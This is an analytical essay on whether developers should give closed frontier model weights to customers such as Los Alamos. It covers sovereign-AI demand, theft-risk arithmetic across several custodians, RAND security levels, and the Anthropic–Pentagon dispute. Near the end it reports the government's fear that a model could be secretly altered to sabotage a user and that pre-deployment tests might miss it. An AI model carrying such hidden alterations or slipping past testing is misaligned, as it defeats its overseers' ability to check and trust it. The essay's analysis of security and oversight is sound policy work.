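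All seven countries had released their models openly or intended to, and several had started from Meta's open-weight Llama. Taiwan built its model from Llama for $7.4 million. These governments wanted weights, but they could get them without persuading a closed developer to make an exception. The resulting models were far weaker than the best American ones. Singapore's first had at most 7 billion weights, while outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion. But it was better than GPT-4 at judging the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages, and local languages were a major reason these governments wanted their own models.

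Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted about 40 such projects in 2024 and nearly 130, in more than 50 countries, by January 2026. The Los Alamos delivery falls within that period, but Chavez attributes much of the interest to unease about American policy, including tariff disputes and doubts about alliances. The loss of access that governments feared then happened in the June shutdown. None of the politicians whom Nolan quotes mentions Los Alamos. So fear of being cut off explains far more of the visible demand for control than the Los Alamos delivery does. That fear has mainly led governments to seek substitutes for American models, and only occasionally local copies of them.

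European governments have treated other American software similarly. In June 2026 France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it was replacing Palantir's data-analysis software with a product from the French company ChapsVision, according to the German Marshall Fund, and Germany's equivalent agency has also changed suppliers. An agency worried about its supplier can ask for a copy of the product that it controls completely, but these two preferred to switch.

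Most European institutions still seem willing to rent access to AI rather than hold the weights. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published nine days before the shutdown, would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts and leave the rest open to all suppliers. Critics called the wider package feeble and blamed pressure from Washington, so the figure may understate how much sovereignty Europeans want. But it does suggest that their governments will accept only limited inconvenience to get it.

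### Who runs the machines in a sovereign cloud?

A sovereign cloud is a service designed to keep data and operations under one country's law and control. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what American companies sell under this name and found three kinds. In the most common starting arrangement, the American company still owns and runs everything, but it keeps the data in the country and lets the customer hold the encryption keys. Microsoft and AWS have promised to go to court if anyone orders them to suspend service in Europe, a promise customers would not need if the service were beyond Washington's reach.

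In other cases a local company runs the cloud on American technology. S3NS, owned mostly by the French defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a venture of French telecom and IT firms, uses Microsoft's. The main aim is to keep customers' data away from American courts. But if a closed model such as Gemini ran on machines that S3NS administers, S3NS would hold the model's weights. Amazon has avoided this with its European Sovereign Cloud, which it owns through German subsidiaries and staffs with EU residents.

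Among clouds, disconnected ones on the customer's premises come closest to a delivery of weights. The German armed forces are buying two physically separate installations of air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud for their own data centres, according to Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*. Both are due to be working by the end of 2027. Constellation Research's *NATO to deploy Google Distributed Cloud* reported that a NATO agency has bought the same product for uses that include AI. Google says it can't shut the air-gapped version down remotely, according to IT Brief UK, which lists geopolitical risk among the reasons customers are interested.

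These contracts are the best public evidence that allied militaries want AI on hardware they control. They are weaker evidence of demand for closed weights, because both buyers ordered a cloud platform that can run Gemini, an open model or ordinary databases. If the German military installs Gemini there and its own staff run the machines, Germany will have custody of a leading American model. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected such systems are.

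OpenAI's programme for foreign governments, OpenAI for Countries, offers less. The company launched it in May 2025, the same month it delivered o3 to Los Alamos. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 projects under the programme by June 2026. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and six were purely educational, mostly putting ChatGPT into schools and universities. Iceland offered language data in return for its partnership.

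The Gulf project, Stargate UAE, is the most ambitious. The Emirati company G42 is building the data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The Emirati government could in principle seize the building with the weights inside, but American companies would run the machines. The UAE would get computing power and nearby hosting without taking custody of the weights.

The German project is harder to classify. OpenAI and the software company SAP announced in September 2025 that German public employees would use OpenAI's models through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs Microsoft's technology in German data centres. If Delos administers the machines that run the models, a German company may hold a copy of OpenAI's weights, perhaps sealed, but the ministries that use the service would not. OpenAI has long relied on cloud partners, and this would add a smaller, foreign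 one. That would be a real change, but it would be closer to running Claude in Amazon's data centres than to running o3 on Venado.

OpenAI has also pulled back from some of these plans. It shelved Stargate UK and began distancing itself from a project in Norway, possibly to save money before going public. Britain has one of the strongest claims of any ally to be treated like an American agency, yet the shelved data centre would have given it only hosting, not weights.

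Nvidia offers foreign governments much more ownership. By June 2026 it had led or supported "AI factories", ready-made computing centres for AI, in 25 countries, often with the national telecoms company as operator. It supplies its Nemotron open-weight models and the software for training others. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. Nvidia can afford to give models away because it makes its money on chips. A country that buys one of these centres owns its hardware and can hold its model's weights without needing a closed developer's agreement.

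| Arrangement | Who runs the hardware | Do closed weights leave the developer and its American cloud partners? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's education projects | OpenAI and its cloud partners | No |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle, in a data centre built by G42 | No, but they leave the United States |
| OpenAI for Germany | Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of SAP | Possibly, to Delos |
| Nvidia's AI factories | Often a national telecoms company | No, if the customer uses open-weight models |
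| Google's air-gapped cloud for the German military | Customer's side | Yes, if the military installs Gemini |

### The American export programme

The US government has its own plan to sell allies "sovereign AI". Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies put together "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The Commerce Department can support approved packages with diplomacy, loans and guarantees. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that these packages would help countries build "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology".

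Chavez calls this control at the point of deployment. The buyer decides how to configure the system and which rules apply to its use, and local companies may build and run the data centre. The frontier models, advanced chips and cloud technology it relies on remain American or under American control. When Chavez wrote in February 2026, the White House had not promised buyers uninterrupted access or the right to keep operating if American policy changed. It also hadn't offered them the weights of closed models, which would have been the most direct way to provide both.

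The programme produced some evidence that customers want more. The Commerce Department asked companies how the programme should work, and several replied that it should address control over models and over where and how they run, as well as the risk of Washington cutting off service. Chavez thinks these answers probably reflect what foreign customers had told the companies. "Control over models" could mean having a copy of the weights, but it could also mean the right to retrain a hosted model or to use a Chinese one. At most, the replies show that some customers have concerns that delivering the weights would address.

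### Companies

*OpenAI and The Future of Self-Hosted Software* (Miller, 2025) makes the clearest claim that Los Alamos set a commercial precedent. It says that what starts as a special installation for a national laboratory "quickly becomes a market expectation for the Fortune 500". Miller has a commercial interest in this claim, because Miller's company, Replicated, helps software makers install their products on customers' own machines. The article argues that older business software companies such as Salesforce and Slack could insist on running everything themselves, but that AI companies can't, because their customers' most useful data is also their most sensitive. Miller adds that once the model runs on the premises, customers will want the monitoring and analysis tools around it to run there too.

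The argument about data is sound, and the delivery gave Replicated an example to cite. But Miller names no company that asked OpenAI for a copy of its weights or changed its plans after hearing about the delivery to the laboratory. The article is a forecast from September 2025, and little in the public record since then supports it.

Google's customers are the best-documented companies that wanted a closed model on site. Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* reported that Google credited feedback from its early customers, KDDI, Liquid C2 and the Singapore agencies, for the on-site version of Gemini. Samsung SDS, the Korean group's IT company, uses it to spot faults in factories. Its chief executive, quoted in an April 2026 post by Shirodkar, said that running the model locally avoids the delay of sending data to a cloud and keeps the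 company's intellectual property under its control. Both reasons would apply to a manufacturer even if Los Alamos had never received a model.

These customers may also have got less than the best model. Shirodkar announced in the post that the latest Gemini Flash models were available in preview for connected installations on Nvidia's newest hardware, and that air-gapped customers already had support. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line. Factories may well prefer it, since a model that checks sensor readings all day needs to be quick, but selling it for local use does less to make a developer willing to hand over its flagship.

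OpenAI's agreement with the computer maker Dell does not necessarily give customers model weights, although it resembles the next step Miller predicted. Dell describes a product, the Dell AI Factory with OpenAI Codex, that lets companies use AI agents where their data already sits, "within their premises", according to DataCenterNews US. Codex is OpenAI's system for writing code and carrying out tasks. An agent combines a model, which does the reasoning, with a program called a harness, which opens files and runs commands. A company can install the harness next to its data while the model stays with OpenAI and receives whatever text the harness sends.

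Dell's statement mentions both harnesses and models, so either reading is possible, but OpenAI's standard contract fits the more modest one. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, cover software that customers install on their own systems. Customers may use it only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them, may not modify it, and must delete it when the contract ends. The terms don't mention weights. Dell's customers could have a special agreement, but putting closed models in ordinary company data centres would be a major change for OpenAI, and it would have good commercial reasons to announce it clearly.

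After the June shutdown, foreign banks looked for more AI suppliers, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. They feared another sudden withdrawal and worried about cost, and a second supplier helps with both problems. Banks are natural customers for local copies because they have money and secrets to protect, and many already keep important computing in-house. But a bank with its own copy would have to buy hardware and would still fall behind on new versions. When Anthropic worked on making its models acceptable to the largest banks, it ended up offering control over logs and encryption keys.

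Sellers expect demand from other industries. Cirrascale, the smaller cloud company that hosts Gemini, is marketing it to defence and financial firms as well as public bodies, according to TechIntelPro, but this doesn't show that those firms are buying it. The British defence contractors chose to work on their own model. Hospitals came up in the June argument because, according to the British member of parliament Al Carns, they had lost access to Fable 5. No hospital has publicly asked for the weights of a closed frontier model.

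### Would they have asked anyway?

KDDI and the Singapore agencies would almost certainly have wanted on-premises Gemini even if o3 had never gone to Los Alamos, since Google announced the product before o3 arrived there. Samsung's reasons concern its factories. The German military and NATO have long kept secrets on isolated networks, and they were buying a product that Google already sold. Knowing that an American weapons laboratory ran o3 might have reassured some of their officials, but both purchases can be explained without it.

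The German OpenAI project is a better candidate for a deal influenced by the Los Alamos delivery, since it involves the same developer and came four months later. Experience from Los Alamos could have helped OpenAI prepare its models for machines it doesn't run. But Microsoft had hosted OpenAI's models for years, and Delos uses Microsoft's technology, so the partners had a more obvious starting point. The Dell agreement would be stronger evidence if it included the weights, especially if OpenAI had turned down similar requests before May 2025.

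No developer is publicly known to have refused a customer its weights and then agreed after someone else received them. Nor has any ally, bank or telecoms company publicly cited Los Alamos when asking for a model. Miller did cite it, but as a seller addressing other sellers. OpenAI still offered foreign governments access to its models but not the weights, and governments that wanted weights kept choosing open models. Singapore's national programme, for example, now builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to RUSI.

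The lack of public reports is stronger evidence about commercial customers than about allied governments. Companies that sell to banks and national clouds advertise their products, and a bank that had obtained a leading closed model would have few reasons to hide it. If the Los Alamos delivery had set off a rush of commercial demand, some of it should be visible after eighteen months. Allied weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have the best claim to equal treatment, but they rarely announce what they buy. Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory could have asked OpenAI for the same arrangement in the autumn of 2025, and been accepted or refused, without anyone outside the two governments and the company hearing about it.

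## How much does each additional holder add to the risk of theft?

Few customers hold the weights of a closed frontier model so far, but each new holder gives thieves another place to try. A thief needs only one copy, and a copy stolen from a customer is the same as one stolen from OpenAI. The relevant risk is therefore the chance that someone steals the weights from at least one holder.

### The arithmetic of many copies

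Let pᵢ be the probability that custodian i loses its copy in a given year, and assume for now that a theft at one custodian doesn't make a theft at another more or less likely. Custodian i then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − pᵢ. The chance that all n custodians do is the product of those terms, and the chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

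Nobody has published reliable values for these probabilities, so the numbers in the table are only illustrations.

| Custodians and their yearly risk | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One at 2% | 2% |
| Ten at 2% each | 18.3% |
| Nine at 1% each and one at 10% | 17.8% |
| A developer at 10% | 10% |
| The same developer and a guarded laboratory at 0.5% | 10.45% |
| The same two and a weaker customer at 10% | 19.4% |

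Ten custodians, each with a 2% risk of theft, are together about nine times as risky as one. The next row shows nearly the same total risk for nine custodians at 1% and one at 10%. Without the one at 10%, the total would fall to 8.6%, so that custodian accounts for more than half of the risk.

A new holder raises the yearly risk of theft by its own risk multiplied by the chance that no other holder loses a copy that year. The guarded laboratory adds 0.5% × 0.9, or 0.45 percentage points. The weaker customer adds about nine points, twenty times as much. If Los Alamos guards its copy well, OpenAI's delivery may have added almost nothing to the chance that someone steals o3. If the delivery set a precedent, most of the added risk would come later, from weaker holders who got copies because Los Alamos had one.

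This comparison depends on the developer being the bigger risk. If the developer cut its own risk to 1%, the same laboratory would raise the total to about 1.5%, an increase of half. So the better developers protect their own copies, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from their customers.

For some models, the starting figure already includes the cloud companies that host them. But a host that stole the weights would put its business and reputation at great risk, as Habryka acknowledged in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

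Past leaks give some reason to worry about recipients. In both of the leaks that RAND cites, the weights apparently leaked from someone the developer had given them to. Meta had shared its first Llama model with approved researchers before it appeared online in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. Both companies shared weights fairly freely, so the two cases are poor evidence about a nuclear laboratory. They are better evidence about ordinary customers, whose staff risk losing a job or a contract but don't risk a prison sentence for espionage.

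The risk at each custodian also depends on how many people can access the weights. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking them, whether on purpose, under pressure or by mistake. A custodian with twenty such people has a yearly risk of about 2%, and ten such custodians, with 200 people in total, have a combined risk of about 18%. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can be secure only if at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. A developer can limit access among its own staff, but each new custodian adds administrators the developer didn't choose.

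### Shared flaws, chosen targets and repeated transfers

The formula assumes that thefts from different custodians are independent, but the custodians would probably run much of the same software on the same chips from the same suppliers. Suppose half of each custodian's 2% risk comes from a shared flaw that would expose all ten at once. The chance of at least one theft then drops from 18% to about 11%, because more of the thefts would happen in the same years. Several thefts in one year would be little worse than one, because a thief gains little from a second copy.

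That holds only if sharing leaves each custodian's own risk at 2%. Attackers will put more effort into finding a flaw that gives access to ten sites than one that gives access to only one, so sharing probably raises the risk everywhere. It can also reduce the advantage of a guarded site, since guards don't help much against a flaw in supplied software. For this reason, RAND asks organisations at its middle security level and above to hold their suppliers to the same standard as themselves.

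Thieves also choose their targets. If a spy agency makes one serious attempt a year and always picks the holder where it is most likely to succeed, the yearly risk of theft equals the success rate at that holder. For example, if an attempt on the developer would succeed 10% of the time, adding a laboratory where it would succeed 3% of the time leaves the risk at 10%, but adding a company where it would succeed 40% of the time raises it to 40%. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes security in roughly this way, as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link".

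A customer's clean security record is weak evidence that the weights will be safe there, because spy agencies may have had no reason to attack it before it held them. Los Alamos is different because foreign intelligence services have wanted its secrets since the 1940s. A copy of o3 makes it only a slightly more attractive target, although someone who broke in for the weapons data might take the model too.

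The holder's own government may also be a threat. RAND warns that organisations will find it much harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A private company in such a country could have excellent defences against foreign hackers and still lose the weights to its own government.

Finally, every new release has to be delivered to every custodian. If ten customers each take four releases a year, that means forty transfers. At an illustrative theft risk of 0.05% per transfer, this adds about 2% a year, as much as another custodian. Good encryption should lower the real figure, since someone who steals an encrypted drive still needs the key. But each update leaves behind an older version, which the customer has to erase or keep guarding.

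### RAND's advice on copies

Nobody can measure these probabilities well, so security specialists usually describe a site by the kinds of attackers it could withstand. RAND's 2024 report proposed five security levels, which people in the field still use.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
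| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

SL4 is meant to withstand attackers who can mount more than a hundred such operations a year, and SL5 to withstand the few operations that the most powerful states prioritize most. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

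Starting at SL2, RAND advises organisations to bring all copies of the weights together on a limited number of systems where they control and monitor access, because many other protections depend on this. For example, a developer can't detect unusual access to a copy if it doesn't know where that copy is. RAND also points out that a thief can still get the weights from a less secure copy, even if the organisation is otherwise well protected.

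Delivering weights goes against this advice, but RAND didn't rule it out. It listed on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the five environments where weights need protection. One can read the advice as allowing deliveries only if the customer's site is at least as secure as the developer's.

The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 roughly shows what the strictest version of that condition would involve. It assumes an attacker comparable to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Each weight enclave, the isolated area that holds the model, must fit inside a single building. Only code that has passed testing and has an approved digital signature may run there, and two people with the highest level of vetting must be present whenever anyone is inside. The goal is that by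 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for developers, not customers. But if a developer had to meet this standard and wanted to deliver the same model to ten customers, each customer would need its own enclave, with shielding, vetted staff and specialised equipment. Very few customers could afford that or would want to work that way. A serious SL5 rule would therefore limit the number of custodians even if it had no provisions on deliveries.

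### Are classified sites safer than developers?

Whether a guarded laboratory is less risky than the developer depends on where each would fall on this scale. Developers rarely disclose their level, and outside estimates differ. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Google DeepMind has said it meets SL2, and guesses that OpenAI was slightly above that. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI and probably given in 2025, the SL5 standard's lead author estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts them at about SL3 and notes that Anthropic had adopted versions of a few SL4 measures. Developers' security seems to be improving, but none of these estimates puts a developer at SL4 overall.

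The most persuasive recent evidence is Anthropic's admission that its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, as reported in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's 186-page risk assessment. Anthropic added that no frontier developer can currently withstand these attackers. It also expects the problem to get harder as it runs models on new computing sites, because some site providers have less mature security than others. The same reasoning applies to customers who hold copies of the weights.

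An incident in April 2026 illustrates how outside parties can weaken a developer's defences. According to a blogger's account, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained access to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. This ended the breach because the contractors had never reached the weights. If they had copied the weights from a customer's machine, cutting off their access would not have stopped them from using the model.

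No public source rates Los Alamos or any other classified site on RAND's scale. Such sites are clearly more secure than developers in some ways. Los Alamos runs o3 on an isolated network in a guarded building, with staff who hold government clearances. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible for it within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused as much on physical security. Isolation is harder for a developer, which has to train new models and serve the public, than for a laboratory that only runs a finished model.

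Governments also vet people better than companies do. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest private companies can get to government clearances, and they leave open whether it is enough. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle state attackers and that the government should share classified threat intelligence with AI developers. A weapons laboratory presumably gets such intelligence already.

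But a classified site does not automatically meet SL5. RAND's version of SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, along with dozens of other measures, many specific to model weights. Thiergart and colleagues evidently consider Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's rules for secret cloud systems, a starting point, because they plan to build their complete standard on top of it. RAND also lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

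Stealing o3 from Los Alamos would probably be harder than stealing it from OpenAI, though perhaps not too hard for a determined state. Little of this applies to the customers who might come next. A large bank may defend itself against criminals about as well as a developer does, but it probably has no isolated network for AI and can't investigate its staff the way a government can. An allied intelligence agency could be nearly as secure as Los Alamos, and an ordinary ministry could be far less secure than either.

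### How long is a stolen copy worth having?

One objection is that a stolen model soon goes out of date. A thief who took o3 from Los Alamos in December 2026 would get a model about twenty months old, which OpenAI had long since surpassed and open-weight models had probably matched.

This makes a large difference to the estimated risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy's value to a thief halves every six months while the yearly chance of theft stays the same. A customer that keeps one version forever then adds the same total expected loss as one that holds a copy at full value for just under nine months. Three-quarters of that loss falls in the first year.

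A single delivery of weights becomes less valuable to steal as the model ages, but a customer that receives every new release always has a copy close to full value. A contract for regular updates therefore creates much more risk over time than a single delivery. If OpenAI hasn't replaced o3 at Los Alamos, most of the risk from that delivery has already passed.

The objection is sound when the thief is a competitor who wants to keep up. It is weaker when the thief wants to do something specific that the old model can already do. If a model can help people with basic training make a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models have come out. An old model becomes less useful for hacking sooner, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, so an old copy stays useful for hacking for a while.

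It also fails if the customer has retrained the model on secret data, because secrets such as facts about warheads go out of date much more slowly than language models do.

The biggest exception would be a model good enough to do AI research by itself. At present, a thief who steals a model's weights still has to work out alone how to build the next model. The weights give the thief little of the know-how behind the model, which RAND noted in July 2026 is harder to protect than the weights because it is spread across code, documents and conversations. A model that could do the research would supply some of that know-how, and the thief might build a successor before the stolen copy became outdated.

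Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a developer close to that point, which may not be far off. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models' ability to carry out automated research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Nothing suggests that o3 was such a model, but a customer who asked for a flagship model in 2027 might receive one.

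### Why steal what is nearly free?

A related objection is that thieves have little to gain when anyone can download a good model. If the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by a few months, a thief gains only those few months. This may be true even of some dangerous abilities. When Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking skills, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller, cheaper open models could already do much of what it could. They pointed to work by the security firm AISLE on several of the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. Matching Mythos on some of its best-known finds doesn't establish that the open models are as good overall, but it suggests that the gap is smaller than the announcement implied.

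A few months can still be valuable. The organisations in Project Glasswing, for example, are using Mythos to fix their software before attackers have anything comparable. A theft during that period would remove their head start.

The comparison with open models also has to consider the stolen model without its safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, and the public Fable 5 differs only in having broader filters. So anyone who stole Fable 5's weights from a customer would have Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to approved organisations. The blogger thinks open models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable, in which case the thief would gain little, but offers no test results to support this.

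The gap between open and closed models can't be counted on to stay small, either, because it depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. A developer or its government might decide that the next generation is too dangerous to release. Open models would then stop improving while closed ones kept improving, and theft would become the only way to get the abilities considered too dangerous to release. The objection is therefore least reliable for the most dangerous models.

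Developers also have models they haven't released. Anthropic told Axios that it had no plans to release one called Model 2. Stealing such a model would gain a thief more than the public gap suggests, but customers don't hold copies, so this is a reason to protect the developer's own servers better. It would count against deliveries only if a government asked for a copy of a model that the public couldn't use.

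For o3 at Los Alamos, both objections now largely hold. They are much less reassuring about a customer who gets each new flagship model at release, especially once those models can do dangerous things that open models can't.

### Checking an international agreement

Keeping weights in few places would also help governments check each other's compliance with any future agreement to limit advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that some rules about how countries use a model can work only if inspectors know about every running copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. They list protecting weights from theft among the measures that will take years, so developers and governments need to start on them early.

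Each additional holder gives inspectors another site to monitor, and inspectors would be least welcome at the sites with the strongest case for having a copy. The United States is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors watch what a nuclear weapons laboratory does with an AI model. It could ask for such sites to be exempt, but China would then want the same exemption for its own laboratories, and the agreement would not cover some of the uses that worry each side most. A stolen copy would be even harder to monitor because inspectors would not know where to look for it.

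Other kinds of agreement depend less on the number of holders. To enforce a limit on large training runs, for example, inspectors would mainly have to track AI chips and check how they are used. Copies of finished models would matter little, as long as nobody could use them to get around the limit.

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe still needed years of research when they wrote, and governments may never reach an agreement that uses them. But adding holders is hard to reverse, because inspectors could not confirm that a former holder had deleted every copy.

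## Does delivery weaken the developer's bargaining position?

A developer that hosts its own model can respond to a dispute by cutting off the customer. After a delivery, the customer can keep using the model it has, and the developer can withhold only updates, technical support and the next model. The developer's bargaining position then depends on how much the customer needs those things and who else could supply them.

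### The obsolescing bargain

The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described a similar problem in mining in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government that wants a foreign company to open a copper mine starts in a weak position, because the company could invest elsewhere and the mine might fail, so the government offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the company has built the mine and found plenty of copper, it can't move the mine, so the government can demand a larger share. Vernon called the original deal an "obsolescing bargain". In Chile, where American companies had developed the largest copper mines, the government raised their taxes, then bought into the mines, and in 1971 nationalised them.

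A delivered model is like the mine in that the developer can't take it back. But unlike the American companies, which lost their mines, the developer keeps the original weights and can go on selling the model to everyone else. It gives up only the power to stop that customer from using that version. It has also spent little specifically for that customer, since it would have trained the model anyway.

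A mine also keeps its value longer than a model does. In 1987 Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that manufacturers' bargaining positions generally didn't weaken the way mining companies' had. Where technology kept changing, host governments still needed the parent company, and its position could even improve over time. Frontier AI changes very quickly, so a developer's position should recover after a delivery as the delivered copy becomes outdated.

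Let A be the value of the customer's work with the developer's newest models. Let B be its value if the customer switches to a rival's model or an open-weight one, minus the cost of switching. Let K be its value if the customer keeps running the copy it holds. If the developer stops supplying a customer that has no copy, the customer loses A − B. A customer with a copy can choose whichever option is worth more, so it loses only A − max(B, K). The more the customer stands to lose, the more the developer can ask for. The values in the table are illustrative.

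| Situation | A | B | K | Loss without a copy | Loss with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New copy, strong rival | 100 | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Old copy, strong rival | 100 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| New copy, weak rival | 100 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Old copy, weak rival | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

A delivery weakens the developer's bargaining position only while the delivered copy is better than the customer's other options. A developer with a strong rival has little leverage to lose. Without one, it loses a lot on the day of delivery and regains much of it as the copy ages. Los Alamos has a copy of OpenAI's o3, which open-weight models have probably matched by now. If the laboratory is willing to use one of those models, holding o3 no longer helps it bargain with OpenAI over a successor.

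B is lowest at the start of a dispute, because replacing a model that other software depends on can take months. A copy is most useful then, since the customer can keep working while it finds another supplier. All this assumes the customer would keep running the model after its licence ended. The developer could sue, but a court might award it money rather than order a weapons laboratory to shut down a system.

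### Anthropic's two limits

The best-documented dispute over a developer's leverage is between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Claude probably ran in Amazon's classified cloud, so the Pentagon doesn't seem to have taken delivery of the weights. But Anthropic had no more access to Claude there than it would have had on a military server.

Most of the history is undisputed, according to the August 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But the policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were in place for two years, during which the Pentagon did not treat them as a security risk and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

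In the fall of 2025, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. In January, while they were still negotiating, Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. After that, the Pentagon could not accept the two limits without breaking its own rule.

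The dispute over surveillance centered on the word "lawful." In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a contract that allowed all lawful uses would allow this. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability.

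The Pentagon answered that the law and the elected government determine what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own rules. This is a serious argument, particularly for a system that soldiers depend on. But the Pentagon had already signed contracts containing both limits, and Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither had slowed the military's use of Claude.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and bar the Pentagon's partners from working with it, or it might force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He noted that the threats contradicted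 each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He also promised that Claude would remain available for as long as the Pentagon needed it.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, an order that the government later conceded had no basis in law. The formal designation reached Anthropic on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" to a deal. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's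 products.

Hegseth's two threats would have put the same pressure on a developer that kept its model entirely on its own servers, because they relied on the government's legal powers and its importance as a customer. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Over a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about working with it.

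### What the Pentagon feared

In a memo dated March 2, Michael justified the designation by arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. A customer would hope to remove this kind of leverage by taking delivery of the weights. But Anthropic said it couldn't see, change or stop Claude once it was deployed, and the California court called this undisputed.

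The government then changed its argument. Michael warned of a shutdown in a declaration on March 17 but left the warning out of another a week later. Government lawyers eventually wrote that Anthropic's real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude to reflect the company's moral and political views before handing it over.

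The judge, Rita Lin, found nothing in the record to support that fear. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage. That doesn't show they would catch it, since a model's weights are hard to interpret and testers can try only some of the situations it will meet. But the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. If the worry justifies avoiding Anthropic's updates, it also justifies avoiding OpenAI's, unless one trusts OpenAI more.

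Holding the weights wouldn't solve this problem. Los Alamos can be sure that nobody at OpenAI will change the o3 on its computer, but it would have to trust or test any replacement. A customer that distrusts its supplier can refuse to update, but then it keeps an aging model.

### Two courts and two laws

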